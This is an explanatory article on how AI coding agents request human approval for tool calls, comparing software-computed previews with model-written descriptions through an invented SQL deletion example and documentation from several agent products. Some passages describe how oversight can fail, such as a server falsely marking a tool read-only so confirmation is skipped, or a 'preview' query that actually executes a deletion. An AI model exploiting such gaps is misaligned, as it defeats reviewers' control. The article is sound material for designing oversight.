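# Computed previews and model-written descriptions of AI agent actions

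## How an agent asks for approval and what it shows

An AI agent is a language model that acts in other software by issuing tool calls. Each tool call is a specific request, such as to run a shell command, edit a file or send arguments to an API. Many tool calls are harmless, such as listing the files in a folder, but others delete records, spend money or publish something. The software around the model often asks a person, the reviewer, to approve one of these riskier calls before it runs. The message the reviewer sees is called the approval prompt.

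The text of an approval prompt can be a computed preview or a model-written description. Software works out a computed preview from the action itself and from the state, meaning the condition of the files, databases, accounts or services when the action runs. A familiar example is a list of the lines that an edit would change. A model-written description comes from a language model, usually the one that proposed the action. Both appear as a line or two of text above a button, and a reviewer may have no way to tell them apart.

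### From proposal to execution

A language model produces text and cannot delete anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer declares which operations exist and what inputs they take, and the model outputs a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The developer's own code then runs the operation and returns the result, except for a few tools, such as web search, that run on Anthropic's servers. The harness is the code that receives the model's tool calls, asks for approval and runs them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's Codex are each a harness with a model inside.

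A model often writes ordinary prose alongside a tool call. The sample response in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* has one block saying that the model will check the weather in San Francisco and another that calls `get_weather` with the city and temperature unit as arguments. The harness executes only the call, and the format does not require the prose to match it.

Once the call arrives, the harness checks whether anyone has to approve it. In Claude Code, users and organisations can set rules that deny a call, ask about it or allow it. Claude Code checks them in that order and applies the first that matches. According to Anthropic, the program enforces these rules rather than the model, so an instruction in the conversation cannot loosen them. Commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only mostly run without a prompt, and in auto mode a classifier reviews actions instead of a person. In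 OpenAI's software kit for building agents, the developer sets the approval rule for each tool. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* gives the examples of a tool that cancels orders, which always needs approval, and a tool that sends email, which needs it only if the subject line contains the word "spam". In both systems, the reviewer sees only some of the agent's actions, based on choices someone made in advance.

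If the call needs approval, the harness holds it. OpenAI's kit records the pending call, pauses the run at the end of the turn and returns all the pending approvals together. In Anthropic's kit, a function supplied by the developer receives the tool's name and input, and execution stops until the function returns an answer. According to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the function can stay pending indefinitely. OpenAI's kit lets a developer save the paused run to a file or database and resume it later. An approval request may therefore wait overnight while other people keep using the database it concerns.

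The fullest public account of the exchange itself is OpenAI's *Codex App Server*, which documents the messages that pass between Codex and the client, the program the reviewer is looking at. For a shell command the order is as follows:

1. Codex announces a pending item with the command and the folder in which it would run.
2. Codex sends the client a request for approval.
3. The client returns the reviewer's decision: accept, accept for the whole session, decline or cancel. A further choice accepts the command and changes the rules for later ones.
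4. Codex confirms that the request is no longer open.
5. Codex closes the item with the status completed, failed or declined.

In Claude Code, a reviewer who answers No can attach a comment, which the model receives as the reason for the denial before it continues. Answering No without a comment stops the turn if the prompt came from the main conversation. If the call is approved, an application built on Anthropic's kit may change the input before the tool runs, for instance by redirecting a command to a safer folder, and the model isn't told about the change. Otherwise, Anthropic specifies that the tool runs with the input the model requested. In either case, the model receives the result and may propose another call, which starts the cycle again.

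### The parts of a prompt

Some approval prompts show very little. The sample program in OpenAI's guide prints the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments, then asks for a yes or no. In LangChain's widely used framework for building agents, the harness assembles the message from a fixed prefix, the tool's name and its arguments. The example in its documentation shows a pending call to `execute_sql` with a query that begins "DELETE FROM". A reviewer who reads SQL, the standard language for databases, can interpret the query, but others will learn little more than that something would be deleted.

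Claude Code's approval prompt for a shell command includes a plain-English description of the command. The example in Anthropic's documentation shows "Run the test suite", then the command `npm test`, then a notice that the command requires approval. The options appear below the notice, and one of them approves every later command that begins the same way.

*User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System for interfaces, describes a more elaborate approval dialog. Its title names the tool or command, and it has an optional description, a code block for a command too long for the title and an expandable section for details such as parameters. A selector sets how long the permission lasts: this time, this chat or always. For a single consequential step, such as a deployment to production, the dialog omits the selector and the reviewer only approves or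 rejects. For an irreversible action, the designer adds either a box where the reviewer types a confirmation or a warning that lists everything affected. The guidance also recommends telling reviewers, before they decide, whether the change is reversible and what happens if something goes wrong.

Leaving aside titles, buttons and selectors, the contents of these prompts come down to four things.

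**The literal action** is the command, edit or set of arguments that will run. The model writes it and the harness copies it to the screen. Like a description, it is model output, but it makes no claim, so it cannot be false as long as the harness runs what it displayed. It can be hard to read, though. One sample command in the Cloudscape guidance fills three lines and gives its start time in milliseconds since 1970. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools, recommends that client programs show a tool's inputs to the user before the call, so that the user might notice a malicious or accidental data leak.

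**A computed preview** describes an action's effect, which software works out from the action and the state without relying on the model's description. Either the harness or a program it consults, such as the database, produces the preview. When Codex asks for approval to change files, the pending item includes a diff for each file, which lists the lines to be added and removed. Claude Code has a similar preview for `sed`, a command that edits text by pattern and whose results are hard to predict from the command alone. In the tool definitions distributed with Anthropic's kit, an internal field holds the file's path and new content, computed in advance for the preview.

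**A model-written description** is the model's explanation of what an action is or does, often written together with the action. Claude Code's tool for shell commands takes a `command` and an optional `description`, and the model fills in both fields in the same tool call. Anthropic's sample code for developers prints the two on successive lines and then waits for a "y" or an "n". The shell executes only the command, so a wrong description would produce no error message.

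**A stated purpose** gives the reason for the action. The model usually writes it in the conversation, above the approval dialog. In one of Cloudscape's samples, the user asks whether the tests still pass, and the agent answers that it can run the test suite to check. The dialog below then describes the command, which runs the unit tests in the current package, modifies no files and publishes nothing. Codex's approval requests can also include a purpose, in an optional field called `reason`. The reviewer can at least compare a stated purpose with what they asked for.

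Real approval prompts do not label which parts are computed previews and which are model-written descriptions. The Cloudscape guidance recommends a description but does not say who should write it. In its example of an irreversible action, an agent proposes to delete three database clusters, and the dialog shows a warning that two of them still have services resolving to them. The reviewer would see the same words whether this warning was a computed preview or a description. It is a computed preview if software queried the network and found those services. If the model wrote it from information earlier in the session, it is a description and may be out of date or wrong.

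Tool developers also supply text. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that offers tools provides a written description of each one and may add annotations about how the tool behaves. The specification requires client programs to treat those annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. Even an accurate annotation is of limited use to someone approving a call, because it describes the tool in general and not that particular call. For example, "deletes records" describes a call that deletes one record as well as a call that deletes all of them.

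### Action, effect and purpose

A reviewer can understand one of these parts perfectly and be wrong about another. The following example and its figures are invented.

A company keeps 40,000 customers in a database table and pays a monthly fee for each stored account. An employee asks an agent to bring the fee down. The agent proposes this statement:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01';
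```

It describes the statement as "Remove inactive customer accounts".

The action is the statement itself: delete every customer whose last login is before 1 January 2024. The purpose is the lower fee. The effect, which is what the action changes in the world as distinct from what anyone meant it to do, looks like this:

| | Rows |
|---|---|
| Customers before the statement runs | 40,000 |
| Customers deleted | 1,184 |
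| Orders deleted along with them | 9,730 |
| Customers left | 38,816 |
| Of those left, accounts that have never logged in | 312 |

The statement doesn't mention orders, but it deletes about eight of them for every customer because whoever linked the orders table to the customers table chose the rule that deletes an order when its customer is deleted. The 312 accounts remain because nobody has ever logged in to them, so their login date is empty. In SQL, a comparison with an empty value is neither true nor false, and a `DELETE` removes only the rows for which the condition is true.

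A reviewer who saw only the description would believe that the inactive accounts will be deleted and the active ones kept. They would probably assume that an account nobody has ever used counts as inactive, and so expect those 312 accounts to be deleted too. But the statement misses them, and they are about a fifth of the 1,496 accounts with no login since the start of 2024. The reviewer could only guess how many customers would be deleted, and could not tell a deletion of 1,184 from one of 20,000. They would not know what cutoff separates active accounts from inactive ones. They would also have no reason to think about orders, although orders make up most of what the company would lose.

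The description is true, since the agent is removing customer accounts that are inactive by an ordinary standard. But the same four words would also fit many other statements, such as one that deactivated the accounts and kept every order, one that set the cutoff at last month, or one that included the 312 as well. A reviewer who approves the description has not chosen among these statements.

Showing the statement next to the description helps somewhat, because the reviewer can then see the date and that the accounts will be deleted rather than disabled. But the statement doesn't show how many customers it affects, which depends on the rows in the table, or what happens to their orders, which depends on a rule in another table's definition. A database expert might wonder about empty login dates, but would still have to check the table to find out whether there are any.

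The reviewer can learn even less about the effect from the stated purpose. They may agree that the company should pay less for dead accounts, and the statement would partly achieve that. But it would also cause the loss of 9,730 orders, which has nothing to do with the fee. A reviewer who approves because the reason is good approves that loss too, since the harness will run the statement whatever the reason for it.

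## Previews computed from the action itself

The reviewer of the customer deletion could not learn about the 9,730 orders from the approval prompt. But any program with access to the database can read the rule that deletes them and count the affected rows. A computed preview can show the reviewer facts like these before the action runs.

### A definition and a test

A computed preview is a function of the action and the state:

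P = f(a, s)

Here *a* is the action, *s* is the state and *f* is a fixed procedure that software carries out. The model chooses *a*, but nothing else it believes or writes enters the calculation. So a language model that predicts what a command will do can't serve as *f*, even if its predictions are usually right.

A computed preview depends on the action and the current state, as does the action's real effect. A model-written description depends on what the model has read and written so far, which may not match the current state.

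This difference gives a test for anything in an approval prompt: would it change if the action's effect changed but the model's beliefs didn't? Suppose a developer adds a rule to the company's database so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's support tickets, and the agent hasn't seen the rule. The agent's description of its statement fails the test, because it would still be "Remove inactive customer accounts" even though the statement would now delete the tickets too. If software counts the rows in every linked table before and after the deletion, the count passes because it would show the missing tickets.

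The same preview can pass for one change and fail for another. A count of deleted customers goes up if a colleague imports 300 old accounts, but it stays the same when the developer adds the rule about tickets. Coverage is the share of an action's real effects that a preview can show. In the original example, the statement deletes 1,184 customers and 9,730 orders, so a preview that can show only customers covers about 11 percent of the 10,914 deleted rows. Rows are a crude unit, since one customer record may matter more than a hundred old orders, but the figure gives some idea of how much a correct count can leave out.

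A preview can pass the test and still be inaccurate, because the procedure that computes it may have a bug or use old data, or the state may change between the preview and the action.

Computed previews come in four kinds:

| Kind | Input | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved action | A command and the current values of its variables | Fill in the values and split compound commands | The exact commands | Shows nothing of what the commands would change |
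| Comparison of two states | Current content and proposed content | Match the two and mark the differences | Added and removed lines | Stops at the edge of the file |
| Forecast | The action and stored information about the state | Plan the steps without running them | Expected changes or estimated quantities | Contains estimates and gaps |
| Trial run | The action and a copy of the state, or the real state with a way to undo the changes | Run the action and observe | Observed changes | The copy differs, or the run does something nobody can undo |

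### The action with its values filled in

The first kind of preview stays closest to the literal action. Agents often write code that uses variable names in place of values, so a reviewer may see a command to delete `{folder}` without knowing which folder that is.

The agent harness freeact, from Gradion AI, handles this by requesting approval both before and during execution. Its model acts by writing short Python programs, which can contain shell commands and calls to other tools. According to Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions*, the reviewer first approves the whole program. As the program runs, freeact intercepts each shell command and tool call and requests approval for it, unless a saved rule already allows it. By then the Python variables have values, and freeact puts them into the command before showing it. If the program took the folder's name from a settings file, the reviewer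 would see something like `rm -r /srv/reports`.

This preview narrowly passes the test. If someone edits the settings file, the second prompt shows a different folder even though the model's beliefs haven't changed. But the prompt stays the same if someone moves a million files into `/srv/reports`. Wildcards are also a difficulty, because Gradion AI describes the substitution for Python variables, whereas the shell works out which files match a pattern such as `*.log` when it runs the command.

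freeact also splits compound commands. Shell users can join commands with symbols such as `&&` and `;`, and freeact separates the parts and requests approval for each. The command `ls reports && rm -r archive` becomes a harmless listing and a deletion, so approving the first doesn't approve the second. There is an exception for shell scripts that the model marks with `%%bash`, which the reviewer approves as a whole. An agent that writes ten commands as one such script produces a single prompt for all ten.

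Splitting a command can obscure its effect when one part depends on another. In `cat old-files.txt | xargs rm`, the first part prints a list of file names and the second deletes every file on the list. Shown separately, they are a request to read a text file and a request to run `xargs rm`, which names no files. A reviewer needs to see both parts together, along with the contents of the list.

### Comparing two versions

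A file diff is the most familiar preview of the second kind. The software aligns the file's current content with the content it would have after the edit and marks the lines that appear in only one of them.

A diff is especially good at catching edits that an agent made from an outdated copy. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, and a colleague then adds 40 lines to it. The agent rewrites the whole file from its old copy with one new setting, and describes the change as "Add a retry limit". The description doesn't mention the colleague's lines because the agent never read them. The diff against the current file shows one added line and 40 removed ones.

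To produce a diff, the software needs the new content before the action runs. The content is easy to get if the action contains it or if the harness can apply the edit in memory. The software can't get it for a command that starts an unfamiliar program, unless it runs the program somewhere first.

Even a complete diff shows only the changes to the file. If a line changes from `keep_backups_days: 365` to `keep_backups_days: 30`, the reviewer sees a small edit to one number. The next time the backup program runs, it deletes eleven months of backups. The diff is correct, but it doesn't show this deletion because a different program carries it out in another folder on a later day.

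### Forecasts from a planner

Some programs work out the steps of an action before carrying them out, and a harness can show the reviewer this plan. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, putting the word `EXPLAIN` in front of a statement displays the plan without running the statement. The plan describes how the database would read each table and, according to PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN*, estimates the cost of each step and the number of rows. For the customer deletion, with invented figures as before, it might look like this:

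```
Delete on customers  (cost=0.00..1400.00 rows=0 width=0)
  ->  Seq Scan on customers  (cost=0.00..1400.00 rows=1200 width=6)
        Filter: (last_login < '2024-01-01'::date)
```

The second line shows that about 1,200 customers match the condition, which is the figure the reviewer needs. The first line shows `rows=0`, even though the statement would delete rows, because PostgreSQL's *Using EXPLAIN* defines the figure as the number of rows a step emits, and this deletion emits none. Older versions printed the estimate on the first line too, as in a version 9.2 plan that a user posted to a PostgreSQL mailing list (Rouvignac (2015), in *Incomplete Explain for delete*). A harness that reads the number from the first line would work with that version, but with a current one it would report that the deletion affects no rows.

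The estimate of 1,200 is close to the true figure of 1,184, but it could easily have been further off. PostgreSQL estimates row counts from statistics that it gathers from a random sample of the table. It normally refreshes these statistics automatically, though after a large change someone may have to refresh them by hand. If a colleague has just imported 20,000 old accounts, the estimate may fall far short. The PostgreSQL documentation gives an example in which every estimate matches the real count, but describes this as quite unusual in practice.

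The plan contains nothing about the orders. PostgreSQL uses a trigger, a routine that runs when rows change, to apply the rule that deletes them, and the planner doesn't take triggers into account. One of Rouvignac's deletions ran for more than 12 hours before someone cancelled it. With an index on a table that referred to the deleted rows, the same deletion took 6 seconds. `EXPLAIN` gave the same plan and expected cost both times, because the difference in running time came from the triggers. Tom Lane, a long-time PostgreSQL developer, replied that even if `EXPLAIN` treated these triggers specially, it would have difficulty accessing the plans for the queries inside them. Lane (2023) later told another user with a slow deletion that `EXPLAIN` gives no relevant data on this work unless the statement actually runs.

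So the plan for the customer deletion would be the same whether the company lost 9,730 orders or none. It fails the test for orders, although it passes for customers, with some delay and error.

Users of Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers and other cloud resources, write configuration files that describe the resources they want. Terraform uses these files and its record of what already exists to produce a plan, which lists the changes it would make. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts*, the plan lets people check whether the changes would have their intended effect before Terraform applies them.

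Some values don't exist yet at that point. In HashiCorp's example, one resource needs the identifier of another that Terraform has not created, so the plan lists the identifier as "(known after apply)". Cloud Posse, which has its own set of Terraform tools, explains that computing every detail in advance would be impractical, so a reviewer may approve a change without seeing exactly what it is. This gap is at least visible in the plan, whereas PostgreSQL showed nothing about the orders.

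Some unknown values matter more than others. A reviewer can usually accept an unknown identifier. But a plan posted to HashiCorp's forum, in *Best practices for handling "known after apply" plan verbosity in TPF resources*, shows a disk size changing from 10 gigabytes to "(known after apply)". From that line alone, the reviewer can't tell whether the disk would grow, shrink or stay the same.

A plan can also list changes that never happen. HashiCorp's *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan* explains that this can occur when a configuration makes Terraform reread data after changing another resource. The new data isn't available when Terraform creates the plan, so Terraform marks everything that uses it as possibly changing. Applying the plan may then change fewer resources than listed, or none. Listing too many changes is safer than missing some, but a reviewer who sees many false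 changes may stop reading the list closely.

### Trial runs

In a trial run, the software observes the action's effects instead of predicting them. It runs the action on a copy, or in a form it can undo, and reports what changed.

PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` works as a trial run only if the harness undoes the statement afterwards. Unlike plain `EXPLAIN`, it executes the statement and prints the real row counts beside the estimates. The documentation warns that the statement's side effects happen as usual. To measure a deletion without keeping it, the documentation recommends opening a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together, and rolling it back afterwards. If a developer adds `ANALYZE` to get better numbers but forgets the rollback, the harness will delete the customer records before anyone has approved the deletion.

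In the customer example, the scan line would now show 1,184 actual rows. A new line would also appear below the plan:

```
Trigger for constraint orders_customer_id_fkey: time=412.310 calls=1184
```

This is the first sign that the statement affects the orders table. But 1,184 is again the number of customers, because the database runs the trigger once for each deleted parent row, however many rows depend on it. *Bad performance with cascaded deletes* (Bürger) shows a trigger line with 500 calls for a deletion of about 500 sessions, and a plan that Raudsepp posted in *Seeing foreign key lookups in explain output* (2011) has 10,000 calls for 10,000 deleted rows. A reviewer who doesn't know how calls are counted could easily think that the statement deletes 1,184 orders.

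A simpler trial is to run the deletion inside a transaction, note the result and roll back. PostgreSQL would return `DELETE 1184`. According to PostgreSQL's *DELETE*, this count is the number of rows deleted, which can be lower than the number that matched the condition if a trigger prevented some deletions. The definition doesn't mention rows in other tables, and the count has confused users. *psql reports back wrong number of affected rows* (Moller, 2011) describes a table of issues in which each issue could have a parent in the same table. Deleting one parent also removed its five children, but PostgreSQL reported `DELETE 1`. Lane replied that the count gave the rows deleted from that table and that cascaded deletions, which follow from a rule, were not relevant. Moller pointed out that all six rows had been in that table.

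Another participant, David Johnston, defended leaving dependent rows out of the count. If they were included, he argued, a user who saw `DELETE 1000` couldn't tell whether the condition had matched the one intended row, with 999 others depending on it, or had wrongly matched 1,000. This is a good reason to report cascaded deletions separately but not to omit them, and Johnston suggested a separate notice with their number. Six years later, in *Number of rows affected by ON CASCADE*, Dan (2017) asked the same mailing list how to obtain that number.

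A harness can get it by counting both tables before and after. The comments below give the results, and the total number of orders is another invented figure:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
SELECT count(*) FROM customers;   -- 40000
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;      -- 486300
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01';
SELECT count(*) FROM customers;   -- 38816
SELECT count(*) FROM orders;      -- 476570
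ROLLBACK;
```

The setting on the first line keeps the second count from including orders that other people add during the trial. The two order counts differ by 9,730.

| Preview | Customers | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| `EXPLAIN` | About 1,200 | Nothing |
| `EXPLAIN ANALYZE`, rolled back | 1,184 | A trigger line with 1,184 calls |
| Delete count, rolled back | 1,184 | Nothing |
| Counts before and after, rolled back | 40,000 falls to 38,816 | 486,300 falls to 476,570 |

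All four previews are computed and none contains a false number, but an ordinary reviewer would learn about the orders only from the last one, which includes them because someone chose to count that table. A harness can find the tables to count automatically by reading the database's own records of how tables are linked. It should follow those links from table to table, since deleting an order may in turn delete its invoice lines. Even then, the counts leave out rows that are changed but not deleted.

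The counts also don't show the 312 accounts that have never logged in. These accounts remain after the deletion, along with 38,504 others, and nothing in the action or the state marks them as ones the employee wanted to delete. A computed preview can show everything an action does without showing that the action fails to do what someone asked for.

#### The cost of trying

A trial on a live database does the same work as the real action. MacWright (2024) describes a database in which deleting a single row could hang for minutes and take down the production system, because each deletion also searched another table that was huge or poorly indexed. A rolled-back trial would have caused the same outage. `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` can be even slower than running the statement normally because it measures each step, and Lane remarked to Rouvignac that it isn't much help when the statement takes too long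 to run.

A rollback also doesn't undo everything. PostgreSQL numbers new rows with counters called sequences. According to PostgreSQL's *Sequence Manipulation Functions*, a number taken from a sequence does not become available again if the transaction fails or rolls back. If a program resets a sequence to a different value, other users see the new value immediately, and a rollback doesn't reverse it. Suppose the company's database writes a numbered log entry for every deleted customer. Rolling back the trial would remove the 1,184 entries but leave a permanent gap in the log's numbering. Missing numbers usually do no harm, though they could matter to an auditor who treats a gap as a sign that someone has removed records.

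#### Trial runs for files

File systems usually can't roll back changes, so a trial run of shell commands needs an extra mechanism. In *NaSh*, Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) proposed a design for a shell that accepts requests in ordinary language and has a language model write the code. In one example, a user asks the shell to delete all log files in the folder `/logs`. The request doesn't specify whether to include subfolders, which files count as log files or what to do about a hidden file such as `.system.log`. The code would settle all three, perhaps without the user noticing.

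One mechanism they consider is an overlay, a temporary layer on top of the real files. The command runs as usual and can read the real files, but its writes and deletions affect only the layer. The user can then inspect the layer and either copy its changes to the real files or discard it. Used this way, an overlay gives a true preview, because the user sees what the command did before any real file has changed.

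Gyawali and colleagues nevertheless decided against an overlay, because they wanted users to be able to keep working and undo a command much later. Other programs can't see the changes in an overlay until the user commits them, and after that the user can no longer undo them. If the user postpones the decision for many commands, the layers accumulate and the system must search through them for every file. Changes to certain system settings, which Linux presents as files, don't take effect in an overlay.

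NaSh would use an inverse overlay instead. The command changes the real files immediately, and the system saves the old version of each changed file in a separate layer. Software uses that layer to produce an effect summary, which lists the files and folders the command added, deleted or modified. The summary has the same content as a computed preview but comes after the command has run, so the user decides whether to keep the changes, not whether to allow them. This works for files the system can restore, but restoring a file can cause trouble if later commands relied on the newer version. NaSh leaves most such conflicts for users to resolve.

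#### Simulated balances

Some cryptocurrency wallets, or services they use, run a proposed transaction against a copy of the blockchain's current records and display the balances that would result. For a simple transfer, this is nearly everything the reviewer needs. But a transaction can also give someone permission to withdraw tokens later, which leaves the token balance unchanged. As with the delete count, a preview limited to balances could then be accurate but omit the main risk. It would show almost no change, even though the other party could then empty the account.

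### Limits common to every kind

#### Effects outside the tool's view

Software can only preview what it can model or observe. Terraform configurations may contain provisioners, which run commands or scripts to prepare a new server for use. HashiCorp advises users to try all alternatives first, because Terraform can't predictably model what a provisioner does. OpenTofu's *Provisioners*, the documentation of an open-source tool that grew out of Terraform, explains that this is because a provisioner can in principle take any action. Terraform's plan may therefore list a new server in full detail but leave out the effects of the script that runs on it.

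Calls to outside services are harder still, because the software can't contain them or reliably undo them. If a script sends an email during a trial run, the recipient really gets it. NaSh would block network access by default and allow it only with the user's permission, but under the basic design the user must allow all such calls or none. Blocking them also changes what the trial can show. For example, a script that downloads a list and deletes the files on it will delete nothing if it can't download the list. Gyawali and colleagues suggest skipping each blocked call and any code that depends on it, running the rest, and then asking the user about the blocked calls together. For one data-analysis script, this would reduce four prompts to one, but the user would still approve the calls without seeing their results.

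An empty preview is therefore ambiguous. "No changes" may mean that the software checked everything and found no changes, or that it didn't check the place where the change would occur. A harness can remove some of the ambiguity by listing what it checked, for example "customers and orders counted; emails and outside services not checked".

#### Estimates that look like measurements

PostgreSQL's plan contains an estimate, and people who work with databases know to read it as one. If a harness turns it into "This will delete 1,200 customers", the number looks like an exact count, and the reviewer can't tell that it came from a sample or that it may be a day old. The harness should write "about 1,200 customers" and preferably give the age of the statistics.

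#### A copy that differs from production

Running the trial on a copy avoids the risk to the live system, but the preview then describes the copy, which may date from last month, lack the rule about orders or contain only a few test customers. Companies often replace personal data in test copies, and if the replacement gave every customer a recent login date, the trial would show that the statement deletes nobody. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, results from a toy-sized table also don't carry over to a large one, because the planner may choose a different plan. A deletion that takes a moment on 50 rows may block a production table for an hour.

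#### A display that is cut short

Even when the software computes every change, the reviewer may see only some of them. In the plan posted to HashiCorp's forum, lines such as "4 unchanged attributes hidden" replace the settings that stay the same, and a summary at the end gives the total as one change. Hiding unchanged settings is sensible because it leaves more room for the ones that would change. But a harness that shows only the first 50 lines of a 400-line diff can hide important changes, such as deleted files listed at the end. It would be safer to show the totals and deletions first, and to state how much of the preview is hidden.

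### Preview queries that the model writes

A harness can't have a ready-made preview for every action. The model can fill the gap by writing a query that previews its own proposal. Before the customer deletion, it might suggest this one:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-01-01';
```

The harness runs the query and shows the answer, 1,184. The number comes from the database and the model can't alter it, but the model chose what to count.

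The test separates these two parts. If a colleague imports 300 old accounts, the answer changes to 1,484, even though the model has no information about the import. If a developer adds the rule about support tickets, the answer stays the same, because the query only looks at customers. A model that has no information about a rule won't write a query that reveals it. Under the definition, *f* is no longer fixed, because the model wrote part of it. The result is a computed answer to a model-written question, and the model's information limits what that answer covers.

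The query may also fail to match the action. If the deletion used the cutoff 2024 and the query used 2023, the reviewer would see an accurate count of the wrong customers. For simple statements, a harness can prevent this by building the query itself, copying the table and condition from the `DELETE` statement into a `SELECT`. It then follows the same procedure for every deletion, and the result is an ordinary computed preview with the limits of a customer count.

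A model-written query can still add information that a standard preview lacks. No general procedure would count the accounts that have never logged in, but a model might write a query to do so based on the employee's purpose, and find the 312. Such a query is therefore best used alongside the harness's own preview, with its text shown next to the result so that the reviewer can see what was counted.

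The harness must also run the query itself. If the model ran it earlier in the session and then writes "this affects 1,184 customers", that sentence is a description, and the model could have misread the result or reproduced it incorrectly. The harness must also treat the query as a possible action. A model could offer `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE ...` as a preview, which executes the delete. If the harness ran it without a transaction, the customer records would be deleted before the reviewer saw the prompt.

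### Safety labels from a tool's author

Labels that developers attach to their tools pose the opposite problem, because the model has no part in writing them. The annotations in the Model Context Protocol are labels of this kind. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four that bear on risk:

| Annotation | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
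| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something and not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | True |

Software that follows the defaults treats a tool without labels as potentially destructive. However, many tools have no labels, and client programs vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

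An annotation fails the test for a computed preview because it doesn't depend on the action's effect. It stays the same for every call and every state. If the author later changes a search tool so that it also deletes old results, the label `readOnlyHint: true` stays until somebody edits it. An annotation isn't a model-written description either, since it doesn't depend on the model's beliefs.

The people who designed the protocol disagreed about how useful annotations are. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked during the original review how a client could use an annotation it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the reference for the protocol's C# software kit,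 is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

Model Context Protocol notes that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete a user's files. A reviewer would probably never see the false label, since as of March 2026 no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts. But clients usually respond to `readOnlyHint: true` by skipping the confirmation, so a client that relied on the label would delete the files without asking anyone.

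Annotations are more useful when the same organisation runs both the server and the client. That organisation can use the annotations on its own tools to decide which calls need approval, then show the reviewer a computed preview of each. For `delete_file`, the annotation would trigger the approval prompt, and the harness would look up which file the call names, how large it is and whether a backup exists.

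A working group on annotations is considering whether software should evaluate some of them when a tool is called, instead of fixing them in advance. A label could then depend on the arguments and the state, so the same tool might be labeled harmless for one call and destructive for another. Such a label would meet the formal definition of a computed preview, but the server would compute it, and a dishonest server could mislabel a single call as easily as it mislabels a tool. Where a guarantee is needed, the Model Context Protocol recommends controls that don't depend on the server's honesty, such as blocking its network access or running it in a sandbox.

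## Descriptions written by the model

Unlike an annotation, a model-written description is new for each call, so it can mention the particular file or table involved. But the model usually writes it before the action has run.

### How the model composes a description

A language model works from its context, which is all the text it has in front of it when it writes the next word. In an agent's session, this includes the developer's instructions, the definitions of the tools, the user's requests, the model's own earlier messages and the results of earlier tool calls. A model-written description is a function of the context:

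D = g(c)

Here *c* is the context and *g* is the model. The formula for a computed preview was P = f(a, s), where *a* is the action and *s* is the state. The action can influence both the preview and the description, because a model that writes the command first has it in its context when it writes the description. Only the preview takes the state as a direct input.

The description can still reflect the state through what the agent has read, but that information may be out of date. In the earlier configuration file example, the description omitted a colleague's 40 lines because the agent had read the file before the colleague added them.

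The model's context may also contain less than a tool returned. GitHub (2026) reports that its Copilot agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, compresses long output from tests, builds and package managers before the model receives it, partly to reduce costs. If the compression removes a warning, the model can't consider it when describing its next command.

*g* can also give different outputs for the same input, whereas *f* is a fixed procedure. Models usually generate words partly at random, so the same context can produce one description that mentions a risk and another that doesn't.

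### What coding agents show

The text that accompanies a shell command varies between five widely used coding agents:

| Product | Text about the command | Who or what writes it | What else the reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Short description | The model that proposes the command | The command |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Short description | The model that proposes the command | The command |
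| Codex | Justification | The model that proposes the command | The command and its folder |
| Cursor | Title and a reason for asking | Probably the model for the title, a rule or classifier for the reason | The command |
| Copilot in VS Code | Risk level and safety explanation (experimental) | A model | The tool's inputs, in details the reviewer can expand |

Claude Code's tool definition specifies a description of five to ten words in the active voice, such as "List files in current directory" for `ls` or "Install package dependencies" for `npm install`. The description is optional, as it is in Gemini CLI's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)*, which requires only the exact command. Google instructs the model to explain the purpose and potential impact of any command that modifies files or the system. For file edits, the reviewer sees a diff, according to Gemini CLI's *Tools reference*. Gemini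 CLI can therefore show the reviewer a computed preview of an edit but only a model's description of a command that would change the same file.

When a command needs more access than Codex's default sandbox allows, the model requests approval and gives its reason in a field called `justification`. The sandbox typically limits commands to the current workspace and blocks network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The blogger luna-shi, who read Codex's source code, lists `justification` in the record that Codex builds for each command, along with the command and its sandbox permissions.

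Some Codex requests go to an automatic reviewer, which is also a model. Cunningham's note on a change to that reviewer, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, describes the first model's justification for its action as "agent-authored". Cunningham kept the justification in the structured record of the action but stopped Codex from also adding it to the reviewer's background information. The reviewer still reads the justification, as a human reviewer would.

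Cursor's prompts confused some users. In *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, a user named king complained about a prompt that gave the reason "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50". An allowlist is a list of commands that may run without approval. king wanted "Checking server load as you requested" instead. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, said that the reason only explained why Cursor was asking for permission, and that the title above it already explained the command's purpose. Software produced the line about the allowlist, but the line isn't a computed preview because it doesn't show what the command would do. A command that shut the server down would get the same reason if it weren't on the list.

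*Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*, a request from another Cursor user, proposes a button that would break a command into its programs, settings and expected outcome. Someone who also appears to work for Cursor replied, agreeing that the prompt showed only why the agent had paused and suggesting that users paste the command into a separate chat in the meantime. Both requests are reasonable, since few people can read a long chain of shell commands, but meeting them would add more model-written text.

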